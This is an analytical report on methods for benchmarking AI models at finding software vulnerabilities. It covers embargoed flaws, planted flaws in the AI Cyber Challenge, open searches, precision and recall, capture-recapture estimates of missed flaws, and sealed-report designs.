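The discussion Stanley started was mainly about a newer risk from the companies that provide AI models. Developers were using hosted models to help write fixes and advisories for embargoed flaws, and Stanley worried that the companies would train on those conversations. Bachmeyer advised treating any use of a cloud service as a breach of the embargo. He argued that if such use became common, the services would become immensely valuable targets for attackers.

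Dahlman was less worried about training, since a 14-day embargo is far shorter than the time it takes to train a large model. Stanley's colleagues estimate that new data takes about six months to reach a hosted model. If that is right, a provider can't train a model on an embargoed flaw in time to spoil the same test. But if a tester used the same flaw to test a provider's models in May and again in November, the later model might well have been trained on the earlier one's answer.

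A blind test gives the provider less information about the flaw than ordinary maintenance does, because a developer who wants help with a fix has to describe the flaw. The tester sends only public code, so the provider's logs contain a description of the flaw only if the model finds it. However, a successful run may leave a complete report and a working proof of concept on the provider's computers.

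### Keeping the finding from the provider

The simplest remedy is a contract under which the provider doesn't store prompts or outputs. Some providers already promise in their business licences that a model will not learn from a customer's conversations, though Stanley noted that customers may doubt the promise or the provider's competence to keep it. Not storing data also makes it harder for providers to detect misuse, and a search for vulnerabilities looks a lot like the start of an attack. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring. That would suit a test well, as long as the monitoring doesn't interrupt the runs.

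Testers can avoid relying on a promise by running the model on their own machines, so that no data has to be sent elsewhere. This is the only arrangement Bachmeyer accepts for embargoed work. But it requires either a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) can be downloaded or a developer willing to hand over the weights of a closed model. The strongest models are closed, and their developers have good reason not to share the weights.

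A secure enclave might satisfy both sides. This is a protected part of a computer where the hardware encrypts data in use, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. The developer would load the weights and the testers would load the target, and neither could see what the other had supplied. Before handing anything over, both sides could check a signed statement, produced by the hardware, of which program is running. The main obstacle is scale, because the largest models run across many processors, and all of them would have to be inside the protected area, along with the agent's tools and logs.

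| Remedy | Works with closed models? | What the supplier of the flaw has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| No-retention contract | Yes | The provider's promise and its security |
| Weights on the testers' machines | Only if the developer hands them over | The testers |
| Secure enclave | Yes, with the developer's help | The hardware and the program inside it |

None of these protects against tools that let the model read the finder's report. Dahlman thought the software around the model was probably a greater risk than the model's training. He quoted a description of the programming assistant Cursor as able to read files without asking for confirmation. The report should therefore never be on the machine where the agent works.

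When a developer tests its own unreleased model, it is also the provider. The supplier then has to trust the developer with every successful report and rely on its promise not to train the next model on them.

### Whether anyone should withhold a flaw for a test

Some developers now oppose any embargo, at least on flaws that AI has found. Tarreau, a longtime kernel developer, argued in the oss-security discussion that embargoes work against security because users stay exposed to anyone who happens to find the same problem. He now removes unneeded details from the commit message and releases the fix. Bachmeyer similarly argued that if a second finder is honest, the maintainers get a duplicate report, but if not, attacks begin while everyone else is keeping the flaw secret. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in May that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret", according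 to Tom's Hardware.

If these arguments hold for ordinary embargoes, they apply even more strongly to a delay that serves only a test. An ordinary embargo lets the software's users get a fix on the day they learn of the danger. Extending it for a test doesn't benefit them, and the attack during the SCONE-bench project showed that the danger is real.

Some people in these discussions don't want to publish immediately. A kernel developer objected in *Documentation*, an email exchange about the kernel's rules, that immediate disclosure tells many people about a bug that few knew about. Bagnall pointed out that AI makes it easier to build an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it is more important for everyone to patch at the same time. Dahlman argued that dropping embargoes wouldn't get fixes written faster.

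Tests don't have to prolong users' exposure, because thousands of known flaws are already waiting for fixes and testers could run models on some of those. Maintainers currently need a lot of time to write fixes. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that over 99% of the flaws it had found with Claude Mythos Preview were still unpatched. By November, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

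This defence works only if the finder reports the flaw to the maintainers before the test begins, the maintainers agree to the test, and they alone decide when to publish. If they are ready to publish early, the testers lose the target. A test would not justify a delay under the kernel's existing rules, which allow a finished fix to be held back only for the logistics of quality checks and large rollouts.

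Even then, a test adds some risk because it gives more people and computers access to the secret. The maintainers should get something in return for accepting that risk. If a cheap, widely available model finds the flaw, attackers could probably find it too, so the testers should tell the maintainers that day so that they can hurry the fix. ROI AI made the related suggestion that duplicate reports help show which flaws to fix first.

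The defence doesn't cover a flaw that an intelligence agency is keeping for its own use, because no one is preparing a fix. It also doesn't cover a tester who wants to keep one flaw secret for many months to compare successive models, unless the fix really takes that long.

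## Testing on vulnerabilities planted for the purpose

Testers who want to keep a vulnerability secret for many months can add one of their own to a private copy of real software and ask the model to find it. Nobody else runs the copy, so the secret puts no users at risk, and there is no advisory or fix that the model could have trained on.

### How to plant a flaw

For an image library, the work could go as follows:

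1. Copy the library at one fixed version and remove its version history.
2. Introduce the flaw, for instance by deleting the line that checks a length, or by adding a small feature that lacks such a check.
3. Write a proof of concept, and confirm that it crashes the copy but not the original.
4. Write a fix, and confirm that it stops the crash.
5. Run the library's own tests to make sure that everything else still works.
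6. Record the flaw's location and type in the answer key.

Testers know every flaw they planted, so they can calculate exactly what share of those flaws a model found. A report that matches no planted flaw still needs investigation, since it may describe a flaw that was already in the code. Testers can also run the model on the original code, without the planted flaws, to help expose guessing.

Testers have no duty to disclose planted flaws. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which ran the largest test of this kind, said it would use its planted flaws only during the competition and never add them to the public code. Testers must still tell the maintainers about any natural flaws that turn up. They can also write new flaws whenever the old ones become known, though writing a convincing one takes an expert's time.

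Researchers tried early on to plant flaws without relying on experts. LAVA, a tool from 2016, automatically added memory errors to C programs, along with an input to trigger each one. Rode0day, a recurring contest, then used automatic injection to give competitors new programs to search. Automatic injection made flaws easy to plant, but LAVA's original method triggered each error when part of the input matched an arbitrary number, and a tool can learn to look for such comparisons. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held from 2014 to 2016, used programs written for the contest. Its successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, put mostly handwritten flaws into real software.

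### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, and seven reached the final. Each finalist built an automatic system that combined language models with conventional tools such as fuzzers. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the final from the organisers' database, the systems' code and discussions with the teams. These researchers include Taesoo Kim of the winning team and employees of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest, so they knew it well but were not neutral.

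The organisers chose 24 open-source projects written in C or Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. They planted 63 flaws of 34 types. Experts wrote most of these by hand, drawing on old disclosed vulnerabilities but changing them so that no model could have trained on the answer. A few were genuine zero-days the organisers had come across during preparation or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz findings.

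In 16 of the 48 scored tasks, a system had to search a whole program. In the other 32, it also received a set of proposed changes to the program and had to find flaws that the changes introduced or exposed. Eight tasks contained no planted flaw and served only as places to look for real ones.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers kept the list of projects secret until the round began. Teams could use models they had trained themselves if the organisers could reproduce them and had approved them at least seven days beforehand. When the scored round opened on 26 June 2025, the teams lost access to their systems, which then ran for about 143 hours without human help. The systems could reach the contest's servers, approved commercial models and the files needed to build each program, but not the rest of the internet.

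This is close to the order a prospective blind test needs, with the system fixed before anyone releases the target. But the commercial models ran on their developers' computers, so those companies received parts of the altered code in the prompts. To reuse the planted flaws on a company's next model, testers would need a no-retention contract, as they would for an embargoed target.

Systems earned points for four kinds of submission:

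| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether a supplied bug report is correct | 0.5 to 1 |
| A link between findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The value of the first three kinds fell by half over the time allowed, which was 12 hours for a whole program and 6 hours for a set of changes. To discourage guessing, the organisers multiplied each task's score by

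**1 − (1 − r)⁴**

where r is the share of counted submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right only half the time lost about 6%. That is a mild penalty, considering how much of a maintainer's time a wrong report can waste.

The total score is a poor measure of discovery. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for inputs that triggered flaws, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but finished sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the difference in scores to whether the teams' systems kept running. One task needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused two of the systems to fail. Every team used several language models, so the team ranking cannot be used to rank the models.

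### What the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. The original announcement said there were 70 planted flaws, which DARPA later corrected to 63. Programme manager Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge* still use the old figure, which gives a discovery rate of 77% instead of 86%. Even planted flaws can be hard to count, because under the contest's rules the organisers decided after the round which crashes belonged to the same flaw.

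| | DARPA, corrected announcement | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 63 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 54 | No total stated |
| Planted flaws patched | 43 | No total stated |
| Real flaws found | 18 | 25, in 10 projects |
| Real flaws patched | 11 | 12 |

DARPA's announcement also contains a smaller error, giving the patching rate as 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) repeats it. The systems patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted but 80% of the 54 they found. The later paper's higher count of real flaws probably reflects further checking, since Carney's slides described the information on them as incomplete until disclosure was finished. All seven teams found at least one real flaw.

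Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel on the same programs and found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 that the fuzzers could not, and the researchers give language models most of the credit for these. If DARPA's total of 54 is right, a fuzzer could have found the other 32. The organisers made some of these easy on purpose, because they wanted certain tasks to test patching and the sorting of duplicates. A better measure of what AI added is therefore the share of flaws missed by fuzzing that the contest systems found, which was 22 of 29, or 76%.

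Even that figure overstates how well the systems search, because 15 of the 22 flaws were in tasks that came with a set of changes. The sets that contained a planted flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, so the system had a very good idea of where to look. Only seven flaws came from searching a whole program, which is closer to CyberGym's level 0.

DARPA (2024) reports that the systems in the 2024 semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, and also found one real bug, in the database program SQLite3. Carney puts the number of planted flaws at 59, which makes the discovery rate 37%. The rate rose to 86% a year later, but the two rounds used different programs and different flaws, so the rates are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the organisers of future contests enter their own baseline systems, which would make such comparisons easier.

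Agents scored much lower on a later test. *ZeroDayBench*, listed by the machine-learning conference ICLR, asked them to find and patch 22 new critical vulnerabilities in open-source code. It concluded that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 could not yet solve its tasks on their own. Newer systems have since overtaken those models, as OpenAI's run on the Linux kernel shows. The low scores are still a useful baseline for measuring progress if the flaws have stayed out of later training data. Because each task combined finding with patching, they are a weaker measure of discovery alone.

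### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Natural flaws often arise when a change to one part of a program breaks an old assumption in another part, as happened in FFmpeg. An expert with a few hours to plant a flaw is more likely to add new code with a mistake in it.

The flaws planted in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were of this kind. *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025), by curl's maintainer, describes three invented protocols, one named "totallyfineprotocl", each with a similar crude mistake in handling a pointer. New code for reading a web header also copied text of any length into a 64-byte space. The maintainer found the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them, but had not looked closely at the other projects, where the flaws may have been harder to find.

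Zhang and colleagues describe other artificial features. A few flaws were deliberate back doors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions. Two of the curl flaws that no system found were behind cryptographic transformations, which the language models kept getting wrong. Planted flaws can thus be unrealistically hard to find as well as unrealistically easy.

Planted flaws may also be less varied than you would expect from their number. Five of the 63 were the same mistake repeated in one function of the program shadowsocks, and some systems fixed all five with a single patch. In the PDF library pdfbox, six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory shared one entry point, and the easier ones kept triggering before a system could reach the others. Testers can avoid this interference by planting each flaw in its own copy of the program. They should count repeats of one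 mistake as a single flaw.

Testers can check how natural the planted flaws look by mixing them with an equal number of old natural ones, removing dates and names, and asking experienced programmers to sort the planted from the natural. If the programmers are right about half the time, the planted flaws look natural to them. The programmers shouldn't know the project's history, because a maintainer would recognise the old flaws. The testers should also run fuzzers on every target beforehand and separately report the flaws that the fuzzers find.

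Putting an old flaw back into a current version of a program would make the test realistic, since the flaw once occurred naturally. Curl's maintainer heard that this had been a general idea for the contest but did not know why the organisers had dropped it for curl. They probably did so because models may have trained on the old advisories, which is the reason Zhang and colleagues give for writing flaws by hand. A compromise is to reproduce the structure of an old flaw in a different program, so that the published advisory no longer gives its location.

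### Whether the model only recognises a pattern

Experts who model their flaws on old ones may reproduce patterns common in training data, which would let a model score well by reporting whatever looks familiar. Some evidence suggests that many of the contest's flaws were textbook cases. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws to two fairly simple patching agents, which between them could fix 36. They attribute this to the number of flaws with well-known remedies, such as adding a missing boundary check.

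Testers can check for pattern matching by planting a similar but safe function alongside each flawed one. In the image library, they could write two functions that both copy data without checking its length. The first would be flawed because nothing else checks the length, while the second would be safe because the calling function has already rejected anything too long. A model that follows the data through the program reports only the first, while one that only recognises the pattern reports both. With 20 pairs, a model that reported all 40 functions would find every planted flaw, but its precision would be 50%.

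Testers may have a language model write the flaws because experts are scarce, but that could favour or handicap models from the same developer. Ghanem proposes a ratio that would help to detect this, which is a model's miss rate on flaws written by its own family divided by its miss rate on flaws from an independent source. If a model misses 30% of the first group and 20% of the second, the ratio is 1.5, which suggests that it shares blind spots with the model that wrote the flaws. A ratio below 1 could mean that the model recognises the style of flaws written by its own family. Either result could also arise because the two groups differ in difficulty, so testers should calculate the ratio for other developers' models on the same flaws. If their ratio is also about 1.5, the cause is not that the tested model and the writer belong to the same family.

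Planted flaws also become unsuitable for blind tests once they are public. DARPA planned to publish the contest's tasks, and curl's maintainer was writing about some of them by October 2025, so the training data of later models may include those answers.

### Comparing the copy with the original

The quickest way to find a planted flaw is to compare the copy with the public original and read only what has changed. DARPA's rules forbid this, and also forbid trying to recognise the organisers' programming style. Teams that do either would probably be disqualified. The rules also discourage building models that work as a lookup table from projects to vulnerabilities.

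Such rules suit a contest between people who can be disqualified. A model trained on curl's source code might notice an unfamiliar protocol without looking anything up, even with no internet access. The tasks can also contain clues. The contest's sets of changes with a planted flaw had at most 1,407 lines, while those without one had at least 3,200. A system could have told them apart by length alone, although Zhang and colleagues do not report that any did.

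Testers can hide the flawed changes among many harmless ones of the same kind and size. If a copy contains 100 changes and five are flawed, a model that knows what changed must still work out which five they are. To check the disguise, testers can have a simple program compare both versions and rank the differences, for instance by length. If the flawed changes rank near the top more often than they would by chance, the testers need better decoys. They can also ask the model, in a separate run, which functions are missing from the public version. If it can tell, that knowledge may have raised its score on the planted flaws.

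Deleting a check is less conspicuous than adding a protocol because it adds no strange code. But a model that has memorized the original program might detect that the check is missing. Using a company's private program avoids this problem because there is no public original to memorize, though the owner would have to agree to the test.

### Whether rankings carry over to natural flaws

The most direct test of realism is whether models that do better on planted flaws also do better on natural ones. Testers could run the same models on a planted set and on a set of embargoed or newly disclosed flaws, with the same budget, and compare the two rankings. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

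**1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)**

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on planted flaws and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on natural ones, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. With only five models, a random order would match at least this well about 7% of the time, so testers would need more models, or results from several rounds, to be confident that the agreement isn't due to chance. Even if the rankings agree, the scores may not carry over, because every model might find twice as many planted flaws as natural ones.

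The AI Cyber Challenge allows only a rough version of this comparison. Team Atlanta came first overall, earned the most points for triggering flaws and, according to Carney, found the most real vulnerabilities. The order is less clear among the lower-placed teams. The team behind FuzzingBrain, which finished fourth, counts six zero-days among its 28 discoveries. Real flaws also earned points, so the ranking by score and the ranking by real flaws found are not independent. A system that crashed early would also have done badly on both.

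Later work shows that at least some of the skill carries over to real vulnerabilities. Chin, Kim and colleagues (*OSS-CRS*, 2026) adapted Team Atlanta's system to run outside the contest and found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of high severity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has since reported that the same team found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, nine of them already fixed. It also credits 42-b3yond-6ug with finding 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components, and ten zero-days in other programs. Patching may carry over as well. Kim, Min and colleagues (*PATCHISLAND*, 2026) report that Team Atlanta's patch for a real flaw in pdfbox was identical to the one the maintainer adopted.

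These teams chose different software and probably spent different amounts searching it, so their totals can't confirm the contest's ranking. No one knows how many real flaws they missed, either.

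## Testing on current software with no answer key

To test a model on natural flaws that it almost certainly doesn't remember, testers can give it the current version of a real program. In this kind of open search, they run the model within a fixed budget, try to confirm each report, and count the ones that are real. This measures the model's precision but not its recall, because nobody knows how many flaws the program contains. The SCONE-bench scan of recent contracts has this limitation.

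Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors when they searched for zero-days with Claude Mythos Preview, partly because sanitizers confirm these errors reliably. They also reasoned that experts have already found almost all the easy flaws in heavily audited C and C++ programs, so finding the remaining ones is a good test of ability.

Sanitizers don't detect logic bugs, such as a missing permission check, so open searches tend to provide more evidence about AI's ability to find memory errors. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best.

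### A ladder of crashes

Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a tester can feed data into a program. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control over what the program does next (tier 5). Carlini and colleagues give these results:

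| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, each | 150 to 175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful | 10 |

The models faced the same entry points, so Mythos Preview was clearly better at this task. But its 595 lower-tier crashes, from about 8.5% of the entry points, do not give a success rate for discovery, because many of the other entry points may have had no flaw to find. There may also be fewer than 595 flaws behind these crashes, since several entry points in one project can lead to the same faulty function. The upper tiers mostly measure exploitation.

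### How many reports are real

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues reported that human contractors had checked 198 vulnerability reports from Mythos Preview. The contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that this leaves out the rate of false alarms in the model's unfiltered output. The objection is fair, because agreement on severity does not measure precision, and another copy of the model had already filtered the reports.

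Later figures come closer to measuring precision. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 90.6% described real vulnerabilities, but reviewers confirmed the high or critical rating for 62.4%.

By 2 November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. This rate may not hold for the other 31,590, because the reviewers prioritize reports that look serious. Anthropic also defines "valid" generously, including real bugs that someone had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

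Results can depend heavily on who judges the findings, and maintainers can be harsher judges. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also recalls that, of five Mythos findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was a bug with no security consequences, and one was a vulnerability. Precision was therefore 20%, or 40% if the non-security bug counts. Five reports are far too few to estimate a general rate, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data.

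### How counting rules pick a winner

Google uses two tools to search new code in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Big Sleep is an AI agent that reviews the latest changes once a day. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, runs continuously and usually picks up changes within hours. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares the two tools' reports from April to September 2026.

| What counts | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
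|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 441 | 316 |
| Reports typed as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 45 | 37 |

The lead changes as each type of report is removed. Big Sleep has the highest total, but it includes many faulty settings, which were legitimate issues with little effect on security. Removing them puts Fuzzilli ahead, but many of its reports are duplicates. In one case, the system that files the reports probably missed a duplicate because the crash had left a slightly different trace. It closed the report the same day, when a fix for the other report stopped the crash.

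For the last row, Groß counted only reports that were mentioned in at least one fix and that developers had not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour. He calls the result roughly a tie. A gap of eight between totals this small could easily be due to chance.

Even this rule could favour the faster tool, because if both tools find the same flaw, the second report may be treated as a duplicate and earn nothing. A test of ability should give both tools the same frozen version of the software and credit each for every real flaw it finds, regardless of which tool reported it first.

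Testers also have to decide what to count, because one project can produce several different totals. In *MobileCybench* (2026), a test on Android apps, agents succeeded in 77 test configurations but reached only 19 distinct vulnerabilities. The project had also reported 23 flaws that were not in the public record, and maintainers had validated 12 of them.

When a test stops can affect its results as much as how it counts vulnerabilities. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 12 compiled parts of the Windows kernel without source code. Each model could write up to three million tokens (fragments of text) per target. An automated judge replayed every reported crash on fresh machines and merged reports that the same small fix would resolve.

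The models submitted 334 reports. After human corrections, 248 described real flaws that the same model had not already reported, 28 were repeats and 58 failed. With repeats counted as errors, precision ranged from 86% for Claude Opus 5 to 47% for Kimi K3.

Grok 4.7's 18 reports from the first third of its budget were all real and distinct, but only one of its 12 reports from the last third was. If the test had stopped after the first third, Grok would have had 100% precision instead of 60%. GPT-6 Sol found 43 new flaws in its last third, compared with 22 in the middle third, so stopping early would have understated its lead. Testers should report results at several points within the budget.

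### What overlap suggests about the remainder

An open search can't give the number of missed flaws directly, but two searches of the same program can help to estimate it. Suppose that one finder reports 20 flaws and another reports 10, of which five are on both lists. The first finder has found half of the second's flaws. If the two searched independently, the first has probably found about half of all the flaws, which makes 40 in total. For two lists of lengths n₁ and n₂ with m flaws in common, the estimate is

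**n₁ × n₂ / m**

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), software engineers have long used it to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection. In an early application to 13 review sessions, the researchers could not check their estimates at the time because they didn't know the true number of defects.

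The result depends heavily on the overlap, which is hard to measure. Groß gives two figures for the overlap between Big Sleep and Fuzzilli. The first, 25%, comes from matching reports in the bug tracker over the six months. He warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that when developers fix a flaw found by one tool, the other can no longer find it.

His second figure, roughly 60%, comes from experiments that tested how much the two tools' findings could in principle overlap on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. These experiments avoid the problem of early fixes, but Big Sleep's model could have trained on public accounts of the older flaws, which would raise the apparent overlap.

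If overlap means the shared flaws as a percentage of all distinct flaws, then 45 and 37 findings with a 25% overlap include about 16 shared flaws and 66 distinct ones. The formula then gives a total of about 100 flaws, so about 35 would remain undiscovered. With a 60% overlap, there would be about 31 shared flaws, 51 distinct ones and a total of about 54, so only about three would remain. Depending on the overlap, the tools could therefore have missed about a third of the flaws or almost none.

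### The Echo study

With three or more finders, testers can use the number of flaws found by only one or two of them. The Echo study gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same harness and validation process. Of the 121 issues found, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two, and one by all three.

Suppose that there are N issues and each model has the same chance p of finding any one of them, independently of the others. The expected numbers are then:

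- found by no model: N(1 − p)³
- found by exactly one: 3Np(1 − p)²
- found by exactly two: 3Np²(1 − p)

Square the second number, divide by twice the third and multiply by 2/3, and the result is exactly the first. Testers can therefore estimate the unseen issues from the ones they have seen. Statisticians call the resulting total the Chao2 estimate. For Echo's data it is

**121 + (2/3) × 100² / (2 × 20) ≈ 288**

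This suggests that the three models together missed about 167 issues, more than they found. If so, each model had a one in six chance of finding any given issue. At that rate, all three should have found about 1.3 of the same issues, and they found one.

The small overlap doesn't prove that the models are good at different things, because three equally able models would produce much the same pattern if each found a random sixth of the issues. Repeated searches by a single model also vary a good deal. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could rediscover 95 published vulnerabilities that AI had originally found. On average, one pass found 68% of what the same model found in four passes. Four passes by GPT-5.6 luna, the strongest model, found 65 of the vulnerabilities, while one pass by each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68. A buyer might therefore gain nearly as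 much from rerunning a good model as from adding other models.

The estimate of 288 relies on several assumptions:

- **The code stays fixed.** Echo gave every model the same version.
- **The models search independently.** They probably don't, because models trained on similar text are likely to notice similar things. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.
- **Every issue is equally easy to find.** Real flaws vary enormously, and this also makes the estimate too low. A flaw that no such model could find doesn't affect the counts at all.
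- **Every issue is real.** A false alarm usually appears on only one list, so it makes the estimate too high.
- **Reviewers match reports correctly.** If they mistake one shared flaw for two separate ones, the estimate is again too high.

If the fourth and fifth assumptions held, 288 would be a rough lower bound on the number of issues. But Echo describes the 121 as potential issues. It sent 55 rated high or critical to automated proof-of-concept testing, which confirmed 31 at high severity, as Mitchell reports. If half of the 100 issues found by only one model were false alarms, there would be 71 real ones and the estimate would fall to about 113. Ecologists have the same problem when errors in reading genetic samples create "ghost" animals that nobody ever catches again, which inflates population estimates.

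Echo is also a vendor. Its chief technology officer, Eylam Milner, used the results to argue that companies that run several models still need to validate flaws and deliver fixes. Because disclosure is still under way, Echo hasn't named the three projects, so outsiders can't check how it matched the reports.

Some researchers doubt that the method works for vulnerabilities. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects it for fuzzing results because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the results are not independent. Kim and colleagues' tests support the first point, since models produced crashes with 20 different traces for ten known Windows flaws. Their judge correctly grouped all 48 reports of these flaws by cause rather than by trace, so careful matching can reduce this problem. But the test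 didn't include different flaws with similar crashes, which a judge might wrongly merge.

The same study allows a rough check of the Chao2 estimate. Kim and colleagues searched a Windows version from December 2025, then tried the crashes on the September 2026 version. The seven models had found 70 distinct flaws that were still there. More than one model had found 16 of these, which leaves 54 found by only one. If exactly two models found each of the 16, the formula for seven finders gives

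**70 + (6/7) × 54² / (2 × 16) ≈ 148**

The estimate would be higher if three or more models had found some of them. In a second experiment, the researchers ran GPT-6 Sol on the same targets another 120 times with various analysis tools, which raised the number of distinct flaws found to 146. Of the 76 new flaws, 58 appeared in only one run of the 12 targets, so further searches would very probably find more. The first experiment had therefore missed many flaws, as its estimate indicated, but that estimate was almost certainly too low.

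The supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities may have no practical limit. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) found that people searching for vulnerabilities to earn rewards kept finding new ones for a long time, with no sign of running out. Programmers also add new flaws. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate of the flaws remaining in unchanging code may be of little use to a team that changes its code quickly, but testers need unchanging code to compare models.

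### Sealing the reports and waiting

CASP scores predictions against structures that laboratories obtain independently. The closest equivalent for current software is to store a model's reports and compare them with flaws that other people disclose later:

1. The testers freeze the model, harness and budget, and choose the current version of a program.
2. The model searches that version, and the testers seal all its reports, including the doubtful ones, by publishing a hash of them.
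3. Reviewers check the reports, and the testers send the real flaws to the maintainers.
4. For the next year, the testers record every flaw that someone else reports in the same version.
5. They open the sealed reports and calculate what share of those flaws the model had already found.

When the model runs, neither the testers nor its developer knows which flaws others will report. The answer key also comes from many people other than the testers. The score would estimate recall, at least for the kinds of flaw that other people find.

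The weakness is in step 3, because responsible reporting changes the answer key. Suppose that other people would find 20 flaws in the program over the year if nobody intervened. The model finds eight of these and four others. The score then depends on what the testers do:

| What the testers do | Flaws in the key | Found by the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing for a year | 20 | 8 | 40% |
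| Report all 12, which the maintainers fix at once, then count what others find | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| Report all 12 and also count them in the key | 24 | 12 | 50% |

Only the first option measures what the testers want to measure, but it would leave users exposed to 12 known flaws for a year. Under the second, any flaw the model finds drops out of the answer key. The third gives the model credit for matching its own output.

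Testers could reduce the problem by counting only the reports that maintainers receive from others before a fix is available. If ten such reports arrive and four describe flaws that are also in the sealed reports, the model's estimated recall is 40%, and nobody has had to delay a fix. Maintainers would have to log duplicate reports with their dates, adding to their already excessive workload. Quick fixes would also leave little time for duplicates to arrive. If many of the outside finders use the same model, they will tend to repeat its discoveries, so testers should try to record how others found each flaw.

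Testers could also run several developers' models on the same version in the same week and seal all the reports before telling the maintainers. Reviewers could then score each model against the confirmed flaws found by the others. Later fixes can't affect this comparison, and the maintainers wait only a few days for the reports. But the comparison doesn't account for flaws that all the models miss, and it favours a model that resembles the others.

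Nobody seems to have carried out the whole design, but Anthropic has built part of it. Its public ledger listed 7,349 sealed findings on 2 November. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each finding's hash covers details such as the project, the exact version of the code, the location of the flaw and the time of discovery. Anthropic reveals most of these details when the disclosure period ends. It never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding, so it can't hide its mistakes by deleting them. Garrity counted 245 withdrawn findings, though some withdrawals only replace an edited report.

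Outsiders have already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck also describes an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic's report. In a sealed test, such cases would count as successes if the hash was published before the fix.

But readers can't calculate recall from the ledger. It lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, not the programs its models searched without success. When someone else discloses a flaw that isn't in the ledger, readers can't tell whether a model missed it or never examined that code.

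Kim and colleagues came closest to the scoring step. They compared the flaws their models found in the December 2025 version of Windows with 228 flaws Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. The seven models together found 58 of the 228 (25%), and GPT-6 Sol alone found 37 (16%). These figures are slightly high, because the researchers counted a match whenever a fix blocked a crash that a model had found, even if the fix acted at a different point in the code.

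The researchers ran the models on the old version after the fixes were public, so their reports could not affect the answer key. But a model might have trained on some of the fixes, and preventing that is the main benefit of sealing reports before the fixes are released. Microsoft had released 171 of the 228 fixes after the latest published training cutoff in the study, though three of the seven models had no published cutoff. For the other four, the odds of a match were about the same for fixes released before and after the cutoff. The odds ratio was 0.92, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.83, so memory could still have had a considerable effect.

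## Keeping answers out of the test run and the scoring

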